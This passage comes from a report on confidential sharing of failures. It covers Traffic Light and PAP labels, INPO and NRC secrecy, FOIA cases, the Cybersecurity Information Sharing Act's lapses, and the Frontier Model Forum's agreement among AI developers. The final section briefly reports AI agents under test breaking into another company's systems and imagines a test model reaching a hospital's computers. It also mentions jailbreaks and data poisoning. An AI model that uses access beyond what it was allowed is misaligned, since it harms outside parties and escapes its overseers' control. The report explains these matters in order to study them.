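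| Her bank's regulator | No, unless the law requires it | No, unless the law requires it | No, unless the law requires it | Unclear | Yes |

The contractor's row is awkward because the contractor may be the person who has to switch off the dangerous setting. Under AMBER, a recipient can share a report with the organisations it protects, but not with its own security contractors. CISA does let recipients use restricted information to protect outsiders without showing them the information. By the same reasoning, the head of security could perhaps tell the contractor to switch off the setting without saying why, though a competent contractor would guess the reason. It would be simpler for the bank to add a sentence letting recipients show the report to their security contractors, and CISA's guide includes a model sentence.

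CISA's chart of possible readers has no row for a regulator. A bank's regulator is neither part of the bank nor its client, so the bank can't share an AMBER report with it unless the source agrees or the law requires disclosure. GREEN allows sharing within the cybersecurity community, which arguably includes the regulator's security staff but probably not an official who decides on fines.

### As the fix arrives

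The bank would probably use several labels at once. It has to tell the manufacturer, but labeling that report RED would be a mistake, because the person who took the call could not tell the programmers. AMBER+STRICT lets the programmers read the report but keeps it from the manufacturer's other customers.

The bank could send the explanation of the trick to its fellow banks through the Financial Services ISAC, marked AMBER. CISA's guide lets the people who run an ISAC pass on an AMBER report sent to the group, but they must ask before passing on an AMBER+STRICT one. The bank could mark the list of the intruders' addresses GREEN, since a sender may label parts of a document separately. If its security chief also wants to admit that her staff ignored an alarm, she could do so on a call marked RED.

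Once the manufacturer ships a fix, the bank could relabel the explanation GREEN. The hospital's security staff, who are outside the banks' group, could then read it if someone sent it to them. Once most customers have installed the fix, the bank or the manufacturer could publish a CLEAR notice that describes the flaw but not the break-in.

New Zealand's cybersecurity agency, NCSC New Zealand, uses the labels in a similar way. Its *Traffic Light Protocol* gives examples. The agency would discuss the details of a serious breach with specific members of the victim's security team in a meeting marked RED. If a newly disclosed flaw was likely to affect one important organisation, the agency would email that organisation a report marked AMBER+STRICT. It would share advice on dealing with a recently disclosed flaw as GREEN.

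TLP labels don't expire. To relax a label, the bank has to send a new version or tell recipients that the label has changed, and copies of the old version will still be marked AMBER. If the bank forgets, a careful recipient will keep withholding a warning that no longer needs protection.

### No penalty for breaking a label

A TLP label isn't a security classification, like Secret, or a licence, and it doesn't tell recipients to encrypt anything. TLP also isn't legally binding. CISA calls this "one of its strengths", because people in different kinds of organisation and different countries can all use it. They can start sharing without waiting for lawyers to negotiate a contract. But TLP gives the bank no remedy if the rival's head of security forwards a RED report. If the bank finds out, it can complain and stop sending her reports.

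A group can add consequences for ignoring the labels by writing them into its own rules. RH-ISAC's *Data Handling Policy*, for example, adopts the labels for retail and hospitality companies. Any penalty then comes from the group's agreement with its members.

### Controlling what recipients do

TLP restricts who reads a report but not what they do with it. The rival's engineers might receive the intruders' addresses under AMBER and block all of them that afternoon. They would have kept the report confidential, but the intruders would see their connections fail and move to other addresses. If the first bank was quietly watching the intruders, it would lose its chance to find out what else they had broken into.

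The Permissible Actions Protocol (PAP) deals with this problem. It appeared in 2016 in MISP, a platform for sharing information about malicious software, and uses the same four colours as the Traffic Light Protocol. The French cybersecurity agency's policy, ANSSI (2022), explains what each colour allows.

Under PAP:RED, the rival's engineers could search old connection records for the addresses, but only on a separate system that the intruders can't observe. PAP:AMBER would also let them look up the addresses in public databases and watch for connections to or from the addresses on working systems, but not block the addresses. PAP:GREEN would let them block the addresses, and PAP:CLEAR would let them do anything lawful.

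A strict PAP label protects the investigation but leaves recipients more exposed to attack. Under PAP:AMBER, a rival that receives the report knows which addresses the intruders use but must leave them unblocked. That may be reasonable for a day or two while police trace the intruders, but a bank that sees one of the addresses connect to its payment system will find the restriction hard to obey.

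ANSSI puts both TLP and PAP labels on its own reports and uses only eight of the sixteen possible combinations. It never restricts what readers may do with the information in a TLP:CLEAR report, presumably because the attackers could read it too. *STIX 2.1 PAP marking definition* (Kamienski, 2022) describes how to attach PAP labels to the machine-readable records that ISACs exchange, so software could in principle be set not to block an address marked PAP:AMBER.

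Some PAP definitions are also unclear. A GitHub user asked how PAP:GREEN differs from PAP:WHITE, the older name for CLEAR, because the definition of GREEN listed what it allowed but not what it prohibited. ANSSI's policy suggests that GREEN prohibits intruding on the attacker's systems.

### Hiding the speaker

TLP doesn't hide who wrote a report. To keep speakers anonymous, people at a meeting can use the Chatham House Rule, which lets them use what they hear but not reveal who said it, whom the speaker works for, or who else was there.

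If the security chief describes the ignored alarm under the rule, a listener can tell her own engineers that a bank dismissed an alarm on a Friday evening. Under RED, she would have to keep the story to herself. The rule is therefore better for spreading a lesson, and RED is better when the facts would identify the bank even without its name.

FIRST allows people to combine the Traffic Light Protocol with the Chatham House Rule. Listeners at a meeting held under the Rule and marked GREEN could repeat a lesson to their peers but could not publish it or name the bank that shared it.

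### Leaks and excessive caution

Nobody appears to have published a count of how often recipients share reports more widely than the labels allow. The bank would rarely learn of a breach, because a forwarded copy need not show who forwarded it. ANSSI recommends encryption and records of who received and opened its more sensitive reports, which would at least help narrow down who forwarded one.

The US-CERT timeline is labeled TLP:AMBER, yet anyone can read it on a public website. A reader can't tell whether someone posted it without permission or US-CERT agreed to its release and left the label on.

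The sheet's AMBER label also looks like over-marking, in which a source picks a stricter label than the information needs. The sheet lists conferences, changes to a public web page and dates on which US-CERT briefed various groups, though some of the briefings may not yet have happened when somebody wrote it.

Sources are tempted to over-mark because a strict label has almost no downside for them. If a bank marks its report RED when AMBER would do, the bank is safer, but engineers who never learn about the flaw are harmed. Some groups' defaults also favour caution. The Financial Services ISAC treats an unlabelled report as AMBER, whereas CISA tells people to assume that unlabelled remarks in a discussion are CLEAR. Someone who belongs to both circles could easily apply the wrong default. No study seems to have measured how much over-marking occurs, and outsiders would struggle to measure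 it because they would have to read the restricted reports.

FS-ISAC's *More Opportunity, Less Risk* (2025) and Health-ISAC's *FS-ISAC Artificial Intelligence White Paper Series* (2025) still carry the label WHITE, about three years after FIRST replaced it with CLEAR. This does no harm, because both labels mean that anyone may read the document. But if two large ISACs were still using the old label on public documents in 2025, their members may also have missed the less obvious changes to AMBER.

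### Disputed words

A bank that marks a report GREEN may intend it only for other banks. According to FIRST, if the bank doesn't specify a community, recipients should assume it means everyone who works in cybersecurity. The Dutch cybersecurity agency, NCSC Netherlands, has a narrower rule. Its *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)* lets recipients share GREEN information only with similar organisations. So a bank in Amsterdam might share the report only with other banks, while another recipient sends it to a software company's security team in Boston, and both would believe they had followed the label. The bank that marked the report can prevent this by naming the community on it.

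The term "organisation" is also ambiguous. FIRST says an organisation can include all the members of an information-sharing body. On that reading, an AMBER+STRICT report sent to the Financial Services ISAC could go to its 5,000 member firms. CISA takes the opposite view and doesn't let the people who run an ISAC pass such a report to members without permission. A bank that chose AMBER+STRICT to keep a report from its rivals would want to know which reading the ISAC follows.

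Version 1.0 let recipients share an AMBER report with "clients or customers" who needed it to protect themselves. Version 2.0 limits clients to those who receive cybersecurity services, which excludes most of a bank's customers. The term "clients" is much broader for a government team with national responsibility. CISA says such a team may share an AMBER report with others who need it, including regional governments and national security agencies, so a bank's report of a break-in to one government office may reach several more.

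The rules on whether contractors may see AMBER reports have varied for years. The rules that Stikvoort adapted in 2009 included contractors working inside the organisation, and the Financial Services ISAC includes contractors who protect its members. CISA requires the source's permission before recipients share a report with contractors. In its *Frequently asked questions*, the French agency ANSSI lets recipients show their AMBER reports to any type of contractor, as long as the contractors use them only to protect that recipient.

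ANSSI also interprets RED more loosely than FIRST, allowing colleagues in the same legal entity to see a RED report if they need it. It applies this rule only to its own reports and follows FIRST's definitions for everyone else's. An engineer in France who receives a RED report has to check who wrote it to know whether he can show it to a colleague.

### When the law requires disclosure

Because TLP doesn't override legal duties, a source can't use RED to keep a report from an authority that is entitled to it. FIRST also doesn't intend the labels to affect freedom-of-information laws. A recipient may be able to meet a duty to report without passing on the document. If the rival bank finds the same intruders in its own network, it can usually tell its regulator what happened there without attaching the first bank's two pages.

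The Biden administration promised in *Federal Government Use of the Traffic Light Protocol* (White House, 2024) that the US government would follow the labels on information people shared voluntarily, "when not in conflict with existing law or policy." The government has its own reason to keep this promise, since private companies and other partners often provide the first signs of a threat, as National Cyber Director Coker acknowledged in *Doubling Down on Trusted Partnerships* (2024).

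But the exception for policy weakens the promise, because an agency can often change its own policy without an act of Congress. A company deciding whether to send a report marked AMBER would have to ask what the agency's current policies allow. The promise also covers only voluntary reports, not those the law requires.

### Labelled text in AI tools

An engineer who receives a long report may want to paste it into an AI chatbot for a summary. Version 2.0 of the protocol, which FIRST published three months before ChatGPT came out, doesn't mention AI tools, and FIRST does not appear to have issued guidance on them since.

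A company that provides an AI tool over the internet is arguably an outside supplier that receives the text. On CISA's reading, the engineer would then need the source's permission to paste in an AMBER report. A model that runs on the bank's own computers avoids this because the text stays inside the organisation. Even then, a RED report would be a problem if the tool kept the text where colleagues could find it.

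The closest official rules for AI tools are ANSSI's rules on other online services. ANSSI forbids recipients to submit PAP:AMBER or PAP:RED information to a website that analyses files and may share them or the results. It allows them to use specialised cloud services for investigations, even under PAP:RED, if the contract guarantees confidentiality. If the same rules applied to AI tools, whether recipients could use one would depend on the provider's terms, above all whether the provider may keep the text or train on it.

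*Safe LLM Research Workflow*, an online manual for threat analysts, is more cautious. It suggests that public CLEAR material may be suitable for external AI tools but warns against pasting in victims' data or sensitive incident details. The manual has no official standing. A source can state in its report that recipients must not enter it into outside AI services, and FIRST's rules would require them to comply.

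## What the law protects, and what regulators and the public can see

A Traffic Light label has no legal force, so a company that admits a failure to its rivals also has to consider how others could legally use the admission. A journalist might obtain it from a government agency, customers might use it in a lawsuit, a regulator might fine the company, and competition authorities might ask why rivals were talking to each other. US law gives some protection against each of these risks, but much of that protection applies only to information about cyberattacks.

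### The fight over INPO's reports

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone ask a federal agency for its records. It doesn't apply to private organisations, so it doesn't cover a report that one bank sends another through an ISAC unless someone gives an agency a copy. INPO, however, had been giving the NRC copies of its reports on plant failures since 1982 under an agreement between them, according to the D.C. Circuit's *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Com'n*, a 1991 opinion that the court later withdrew.

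In 1984 the Critical Mass Energy Project, a campaign run by the consumer group Public Citizen, asked the NRC for the reports. The NRC refused under Exemption 4 of FOIA, which lets agencies withhold confidential commercial or financial information. The campaigners sued, and the case lasted eight years.

The dispute was mostly about the word "confidential", which FOIA doesn't define. Since 1974 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, had used a test from a case about businesses in national parks. Under that test, information was confidential if its release would probably make it harder for the government to get such information in future, or would substantially harm the supplier's competitive position.

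The NRC had trouble showing that it would lose information, because it conceded that it could order plants to hand over the reports. The trial judge ruled for the NRC anyway, because he thought plants would be less candid, accurate and prompt if forced to report. Appeal judges overturned his ruling in 1987. He ruled for the NRC again in 1990, but in 1991 the appeal judges sent the case back again, asking for testimony from "working-level employees" on whether confidentiality affected their willingness to talk to INPO's analysts.

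Nobody had to produce that testimony, because the full court agreed to rehear the case and changed the test. The D.C. Circuit ruled 7–4 for the NRC in *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1992). It kept the old test for information that companies must give the government, but held that information a company volunteers is confidential if the company doesn't customarily release that kind of information to the public. The majority reasoned that the government will still receive compulsory reports if it publishes them, but that companies will probably stop volunteering information if the government makes it public.

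The campaigners warned that an agency and an industry could now "conspire" to keep information from the public, by agreeing that the industry would volunteer what the agency could demand. They alleged that the NRC had planned to expand compulsory reporting greatly until INPO offered to run a voluntary system and give the NRC access. The court did not decide whether this was true, but held that FOIA doesn't require agencies to use their powers in whatever way makes the most information public.

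Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who joined the Supreme Court the following year, argued in dissent that a company could now make a whole category of information confidential by withholding it long enough to establish a custom, and that no judge would check whether releasing it would do harm. One of her examples was a case about silicone breast implants, in which the Food and Drug Administration wanted to withhold voluntarily submitted animal tests and surveys of complaints. A court using the old test had ruled against the agency, but the new test would favour secrecy, because the documents reflected badly on the product and a company would never customarily release them.

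The Supreme Court declined to review the decision in March 1993, according to the Department of Justice. The Court considered the meaning of "confidential" in 2019, after the Argus Leader, a South Dakota newspaper, asked the government how much individual shops received in food stamp payments. The lower courts sided with the newspaper, but the Supreme Court reversed them, holding that commercial information is confidential at least where its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has given an assurance of privacy, according to the Department of Justice's *Food Mktg. Inst. v. Argus Leader Media* (2019).

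The decision overturned more than forty years of precedent, according to the Department of Justice's *Exemption 4 after the Supreme Court's Ruling*. Companies no longer have to show substantial competitive harm to keep information confidential, even if they were required to report it. INPO gained little because it already kept its reports private and had the NRC's promise of confidentiality. Ginsburg joined a partial dissent that would have required some genuine harm.

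The Supreme Court left open whether information counts as confidential only if the government promised to keep it private. *DOJ Issues New Guidance on Determining Whether Information Is "Confidential"* describes the questions that agencies now ask, including whether the company keeps the information private and whether the government expressly or implicitly promised confidentiality. A company that wants protection should therefore get the promise before it sends the report.

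NRC staff told GAO that their agreement with INPO did not guarantee confidentiality, and that they would release INPO's reports if FOIA or another law required it. The NRC normally has no copy of INPO's plant evaluations to release, however, because its inspectors read them at the plant and are not supposed to take or copy them.

### What counts as information about a cyberattack

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gave much broader protection to companies that share information about cyberattacks. The Act lets them share it voluntarily with the government and one another, and Congress wrote the Act after consulting those who would use it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026).

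The Act covers "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures". Its definition of an indicator is broader than the usual technical one and includes any information necessary to describe or identify a threat, such as a weakness in a system, a method of exploiting it, a way of tricking users or the harm an attack caused. A defensive measure is anything applied to a computer system to detect, prevent or limit a threat, unless it damages someone else's system without permission.

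The table applies these definitions to the bank that found intruders in its network.

| Part of the bank's report | Probable status under the Act |
|---|---|
| The addresses the intruders connected from | Indicator |
| How a blank field in a password-reset request let them in | Indicator |
| What data they took | Indicator |
| Which setting to switch off | Defensive measure |
| The rota that left one tired engineer to judge the alarm | Arguable, because the Act counts a flawed procedure as a weakness if it could help an attacker |
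| What the engineer's manager said to him afterwards | Neither |

The bank's lawyers could approve the first four items quickly, but they would have to think about the rota and would probably delete the conversation with the manager. The Act therefore makes it easier to describe an attack than to explain why the staff missed it. Its definitions also concern threats to computer systems, so they don't cover a cracked pipe. How far they cover failures of AI models is a separate question.

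Before sharing an indicator, a company must remove anything it knows to be personal information about a specific individual, unless the information relates directly to the threat. It can do this by reviewing the indicator or using software. If the intruders sent a bank's customer a forged email, for example, the bank could share the sender's address and the text but should remove the customer's name. The duty covers only what the company knows when it shares, so companies will probably still share some personal information.

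The Act exempts indicators and defensive measures that companies share with the federal government from FOIA. It also exempts those shared with or by state and local governments from their own disclosure laws. This matters to MS-ISAC because its members are public bodies. Without the exemption, a reporter could use those laws to request the report a county had sent to the centre.

### Lawsuits

The Act bars lawsuits against a company for sharing or receiving an indicator or defensive measure if the company follows the Act's rules. Customers whose data the intruders stole can still sue the bank for poor security, and their lawyers can ask a court to order the bank to produce what it told its rivals.

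A company might also worry that receiving a warning will make it liable for ignoring it. Under the Act, receiving an indicator doesn't create a duty to act on it. That removes one legal argument, but if a customer sued a bank, the customer's lawyer could still ask the bank's security chief in court why she had left a warning unread for three weeks.

Legal privilege lets a company keep confidential advice from its lawyers out of court, but the company can lose it by showing the advice to outsiders. Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026* lists safeguards against such a loss among the Act's main protections. But the Act's safeguard covers information given to the federal government, not information given to competitors. If the bank's lawyers directed the investigation of the break-in, they have good reason to keep its findings out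 of the ISAC.

Nuclear operators have even less protection. GAO reported that INPO might have to disclose its evaluations if a party to a licensing case subpoenaed them. The plant's owner must also tell the licensing board about anything relevant and material to a disputed issue, which could include an INPO finding. In 1991, NRC staff knew of no case in which a safety issue from an INPO report had come up this way.

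In 2005 Congress created a privilege that keeps most reports hospitals make to patient safety organisations out of court. Nuclear operators have no comparable privilege for what they tell INPO, so a utility's lawyer might advise an engineer to describe what broke but leave out whose fault it was.

### Fines based on a shared report

Under the 2015 Act, federal, state and local governments may not regulate or punish companies' lawful activities using indicators that those companies have shared with the federal government. Agencies may use the indicators to help write cybersecurity rules, and they may investigate the same incident by other means. If a bank supervisor visits and finds the weakness that let the intruders in, the bank can still be penalized, even if it had already told the government about the attack.

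This danger is greatest in the electricity sector, where the same corporation, NERC, runs E-ISAC and enforces reliability standards. A utility that reports a break-in might reveal that it violated a standard. NERC's policy therefore forbids E-ISAC staff to tell enforcement staff about possible violations they learn of through their work.

The separation limits what E-ISAC's staff may pass on, but it doesn't excuse the violation. Auditors can still ask the utility about the break-in, and the utility has to answer. NERC's standards also require utilities to report certain attacks on grid control systems to E-ISAC, so it receives some reports that an ordinary ISAC would get only if members volunteered them. Utilities can't easily check that the two groups of staff follow the policy, since both work for the same corporation, but a single known breach of it would probably make members much less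 frank.

### Talking to competitors

Antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrict competition. Agreements to fix prices are illegal whatever the justification, while courts usually judge exchanges of information by their purpose and effects. Competitors may therefore discuss how to stop an attack, but the discussion could easily turn to what to charge for the extra security.

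Safety information can also be commercially sensitive. The date when a large reactor will shut for refuelling helps INPO plan a visit, but a competing power company could use it to predict when electricity will be scarce. INPO keeps certain power-marketing data private, and this is a good reason to do so.

In April 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which enforce federal antitrust law, issued a joint statement to reassure companies that wanted to share cybersecurity information. They said antitrust law should not prevent legitimate sharing, because technical details of threats are very different from prices or business plans. But the statement did not bind the courts or stop private companies from suing.

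The 2015 Act went further by exempting companies from antitrust law when they exchange indicators or defensive measures, or help one another deal with a threat, for cybersecurity purposes. It still doesn't allow competitors to fix prices, divide up markets, organise boycotts, or exchange customer lists or future business plans. In December 2024 the two agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which the 2014 statement had cited, but not the statement itself.

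INPO can't use the cybersecurity exemption for a report on a corroded reactor head, so it has to rely on the general antitrust rule. It has a strong case, because a warning about corrosion doesn't raise the price of electricity. Its power to suspend members carries more legal risk. A start-up that lost its insurance because of a suspension might claim that established utilities had used INPO to force a competitor out of the market.

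### A law that keeps expiring

Congress gave the 2015 Act a ten-year life and has since let it lapse twice.

| Dates | Status of the Act |
|---|---|
| December 2015 to 30 September 2025 | In force |
| 1 October to 12 November 2025 | Lapsed |
| 12 November 2025 to 30 January 2026 | In force under a temporary extension |
| 31 January to 3 February 2026 | Lapsed |
| 3 February to 11 December 2026 | In force under two further extensions |

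The first extension came in the bill that ended a government shutdown. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act Expires* (2025) advised companies to prepare for another lapse, which came eleven weeks later. The February law renewed the Act with effect from 30 September 2025, according to *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*. Companies that shared information in October 2025 could not have known Congress would make the renewal retroactive.

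The latest extension was part of a temporary funding bill that the House passed by 370 votes to 48 on 1 September 2026, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes Stopgap Funding Bill With Key Tech Program Extensions*. On 23 November, Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) reported that the Act was still due to expire on 11 December.

Few in Congress seem to oppose the Act itself. The main obstacle to renewal has been Senator Rand Paul of Kentucky, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee and wants any extension to address his concerns about free speech, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). The White House wanted a ten-year renewal.

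The House included an extension of the cyber sharing law through 2035 in its annual defence bill, and 35 business associations wrote to congressional leaders on 1 November asking them to keep it. But the Senate had not begun debating its own version of the bill, because a vote to start debate failed in July over unrelated disagreements about Iran and the size of the budget, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*.

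The lapses give some indication of how much the Act matters. Errol Weiss, the security chief of Health-ISAC, said the first lapse had almost no effect on sharing among its members, according to Paubox's *CISA gets temporary extension through January*. His account is fairly persuasive because he wanted Congress to renew the Act for at least ten years, so he had good reason to report any damage. However, members may have kept sharing because they expected a renewal, and the six-week lapse was too short to show what they would do if the Act expired permanently.

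Sharing with the government probably depends more on the Act, because several of its protections apply only to that sharing. Industry groups told House leaders in July 2026 that another lapse would endanger Gold Eagle, a new Treasury clearinghouse through which companies and agencies find and fix software flaws. According to their letter, the administration had said that Gold Eagle depended on the Act. The groups were lobbying for an extension, but companies do have more to fear from telling an agency about a flaw than from telling another member of their ISAC.

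### What the NRC reads, and what it leaves to INPO

The NRC can learn from INPO's findings, but it may also be tempted to let INPO do some of the NRC's work. Two members of Congress, Peter Kostmayer and Edward Markey, suspected this was happening and asked GAO to investigate in 1990.

GAO found no evidence that the NRC was using INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections. The NRC had come closest in 1982, when it cut its special inspections of plant management from ten a year to between three and six.

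GAO was more critical of the way the NRC issued warnings. The NRC published about 90 notices a year on problems that might affect several plants. Over two years, it decided against issuing about 12 more because INPO had already warned the industry. In February 1990, for example, NRC staff were drafting a notice about a type of relief valve that three plants had set wrongly, but dropped it after INPO sent out its own report.

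Plant operators received the warning about the valves either way, but the public did not. Individual plants' event reports were still public, so a determined reader could find out what had happened at each plant, but not that the NRC thought other plants might have the same problem. GAO recommended that the NRC issue its notices regardless of what INPO had sent. The agency would have duplicated some work, but INPO's confidential analysis would not have been affected.

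The NRC had tightened its rules on INPO's evaluations while GAO was investigating. In April 1990 a House subcommittee complained that the agency had licensed the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire to run at full power without reviewing certain INPO reports on the plant's safety. The NRC replied that plants already had to report serious problems to it directly. But that August it told its resident inspectors to read every INPO evaluation of their plant.

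Inspectors had to compare INPO's findings with the NRC's own, check that the plant had reported any significant safety problem, and tell their supervisors about major differences. They could not use the evaluation as a basis for regulatory action. If the evaluation raised an urgent safety question, they needed a senior regional official's approval to ask the plant how it had responded. NRC staff could not name a case in which this had happened.

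These rules let the NRC learn of problems that only INPO has seen, without INPO's evaluators having to report plants to it. But an inspector who reads in an INPO report that a plant's supervisors tolerate sloppy work has to find independent evidence before the NRC can act, which may take months.

The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said at the NRC conference in March 2026 that the two organisations still have an agreement to exchange information and that their senior leaders meet every year. The agency also plans to inspect less. *Summary of the Reactor Oversight Process Bi-Monthly Public Meeting* (Benney, 2025) describes a proposal to cut the number of routine inspection procedures from 47 to 30. By July 2025 the NRC had started checking only the minimum number of items that each procedure allows.

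The NRC has sent teams every two years to inspect how well plants find and fix their own problems. Under one of the proposed cuts, it would send a team only when a plant showed signs of trouble, and would partly make up for this by checking individual cases more often. INPO's evaluators examine the same subject, so the NRC would in practice depend more on INPO to notice a plant that had stopped fixing its problems. At the meeting, industry representatives also cited a recommendation that the NRC stop inspecting whether workers feel free to raise safety concerns.

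Nieh is confident in the changes partly because of INPO's work. Maria Korsnick, who heads the Nuclear Energy Institute, said that supervisors, the plant's own quality staff and INPO will still pay attention to a subject the NRC examines less. But nobody at the conference proposed that INPO's evaluations should formally replace inspections, and Benney's summary doesn't mention INPO.

Davis-Besse had all of those checks, and its quality staff praised the cleaning of a reactor head that was still covered in acid. Michael King, the NRC's executive director, pointed out that the agency can adjust its inspections if something unexpected happens. That would help after a problem became visible, but by then a plant might have been declining for years.

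Nieh had a reasonable argument for fewer inspections. When he worked for a nuclear utility, he learned it was about to spend nearly a million dollars answering questions from NRC inspectors who had found no violation. He thought the utility could have spent the money making safety equipment more reliable. If inspections regularly have this effect, some plants might be safer with fewer of them.

When the NRC drops an inspection, the public also loses a source of information, because the NRC publishes its inspection reports and INPO does not. If the NRC finds fewer problems because it relies on INPO to find them, people who live near a plant will know less about it, even if no secrecy rule changes.

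### Whether the public should see the ratings

Critics of INPO's secrecy point out that the public bears much of the risk. A family living five miles from a reactor could lose its home in an accident. Executives at rival utilities and the plant's insurer know the plant's INPO rating, but the family can't find out whether it is a 1 or a 4. The family also can't judge whether the NRC is right to inspect the plant less. Ginsburg made a similar argument in the D.C. Circuit, writing that INPO's reports would help the public see how well the NRC was doing its job.

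INPO's officials predicted to GAO that publishing evaluations would make plants less candid, and they gave two other reasons for keeping them private. Evaluations focus on where a plant falls short of excellence, so a well-run plant could look bad to readers who mistook every shortcoming for a danger. Publication would also make INPO look like a regulator, when its purpose is to help plants do better than the law requires.

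Another argument for secrecy is that it helps evaluators give honest ratings. If a rating of 4 could lower a utility's share price, the utility's lawyers would dispute the findings behind it, and the team might settle on a 3 to avoid the fight. The chief executive would then lose a frank opinion, and the public would see a softened rating.

Neither side has much evidence. INPO's prediction is plausible, but it comes from INPO itself. Judges in the Critical Mass case asked for testimony from plant employees that would have tested it, but the full court decided the case on other grounds. The leaked Davis-Besse analysis supports INPO only slightly, because there is no public version to compare it with.

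The lawsuit itself provides a little evidence against INPO. From 1987, when the appeal judges first overturned the ruling for the NRC, until 1992, INPO could not be sure that its reports would stay secret. NRC staff were relying on new reports in 1989 and 1990, so INPO was still supplying them. However, the NRC never released any during those years, and plant employees may not have known about the case.

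The NRC publishes its own assessments of each plant and can still inspect them, which critics can also cite as a reason for INPO to publish. The comparison is limited because the law requires plants to let NRC inspectors in and give them accurate information, while INPO has no such legal power and depends more on what people choose to tell it. Publication would therefore probably interfere with INPO's work more than it does with the NRC's, though nobody knows how much more.

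The argument for secrecy is strongest for what employees say in interviews and weakest for industry totals. In 2011 the oil spill commission published the approximate share of sites with each rating, and there is no sign that plants became less frank with INPO as a result. INPO could publish the same figures every year, along with the number of problems its teams found again on their next visit. People living near a reactor still wouldn't know its rating, but the public could see whether the number of badly rated plants was rising while the NRC inspected them less.

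## How frontier AI developers share failures now

Six frontier AI developers have had a confidential channel for telling one another about failures since March 2025. Like INPO, they publish none of the reports, and outsiders know even less about how well the channel works. A larger group of technology companies proposed a second channel in August 2026, after AI agents under test at OpenAI broke into another company's systems. (An agent is an AI system that can take actions on a computer as well as answer questions.)

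### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) started work in July 2023, and its founding task included setting up trusted ways for companies and governments to share information about AI risks. It spent about a year with its members' experts and lawyers deciding what rivals could tell each other and how to protect them legally. In March 2025 it announced that every member had signed an information-sharing agreement (*FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*). The members taking part are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI and the Chinese developers are not among them.

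The agreement is voluntary and covers three categories of information.

| Category | What it covers | Examples the FMF gives |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Flaws that could compromise a frontier model's safety, security or intended behaviour | Jailbreaks, which are inputs that get past a model's safeguards; data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the material a model learns from |
| Threats | Attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it | Possible attackers, their methods, and indicators |
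| Capabilities of concern | Things a model can do that could cause large-scale harm | Help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; acting autonomously |

Suppose a developer has four problems in one week. A jailbreak defeats its safeguards. Somebody tries to steal its newest model, which is still unreleased. Its staff discover that this model can break into well-defended networks, and that a tired engineer has left a test system connected to the internet.

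Reports of the jailbreak and the attempted theft are the easiest to share, because they mostly describe what outsiders did. They resemble the indicators that banks exchange through their ISAC. The agreement also covers the model's hacking ability, but reporting it would tell competitors how advanced the unreleased model is. The engineer's mistake doesn't clearly fit any of the agreement's three categories, which all concern models and attacks on them. The company would have to stretch the word "weakness" to include a badly connected test system. Yet rivals who run similar tests might find that report the most useful of the four.

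The agreement also limits what members may do with a report. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, all related to safety or security. A member may test its own model with a rival's jailbreaks, create training data to close a known safety gap, or check its systems for a reported weakness. This goes further than a Traffic Light label, which limits only who may read a report.

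A company can follow such a rule fairly easily with a list of jailbreaks. A report on capabilities is harder, because a research manager who learns what a rival's model can do can't forget it when she plans her own company's next model.

### What the members have shared

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) tested information sharing on material that its members were publishing anyway. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published reports on misuse of its models, the FMF helped notify researchers at the other companies. Those researchers may have heard sooner or paid more attention as a result, but they learned nothing confidential.

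In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) reported in *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* that members had begun to exchange the information the agreement covers. It said they had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, and had used them to make their models safer. The FMF had also used the shared information to write guidance on questions in biology and computer security that could come from either a researcher or an attacker, and to build datasets for testing how models answer them.

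None of the FMF's examples describes a member's own mistake. The FMF has good reason not to describe accounts of such mistakes, so they may exist, but the examples it chose are the kind a company risks least by sharing.

In May the FMF called the first year's results "promising" and said sharing had led to concrete improvements at member companies, but it did not describe any. It also has not published how many reports members sent or whether all six sent any. The FMF's executive director, Chris Meserole, mentioned the private channel in testimony to Congress in June and referred readers to the February update for details (Meserole 2026).

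Inspectors found that one company had supplied most of the indicators shared through the US government's automated service. Nobody outside the FMF can check whether its channel relies as heavily on one company. The FMF's claims of improvement are plausible, because a new jailbreak that works on one company's model may well work on another's, but the FMF runs the channel and is funded by the companies that use it.

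The FMF wants to let in other frontier developers, starting with a pilot, and to explore sharing with governments. It also plans to distribute safety tools that are too sensitive to publish. As of May 2026 it was still working on this expansion and had named only its six members as participants.

### Sharing, reporting and responding

In its May brief, the FMF distinguished three activities that people often confuse. Two days later, it presented the same distinctions at a workshop held by NIST, the US government's standards institute.

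| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | Continuously | After an incident, by a deadline | As soon as someone identifies an incident |
| Who tells whom | Companies, researchers and governments tell one another | Usually a company tells an authority | Depends on the incident |
| Purpose | To learn and prevent | To let authorities see what is going wrong | To contain the damage and recover |

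If a model under test got into a hospital's computers, the developer's staff would respond by shutting the model off and finding out what it had reached. They would report the incident to whichever authority the law names, and share information by warning rivals to check their own tests.

The FMF argued that sharing near misses should generally be voluntary. It reasoned that if the law required companies to report every anomaly, authorities would struggle to find the serious cases and companies might become less willing to volunteer early warnings. It also wanted to make sure telling other companies about a problem doesn't accidentally create a duty to report it to a regulator.

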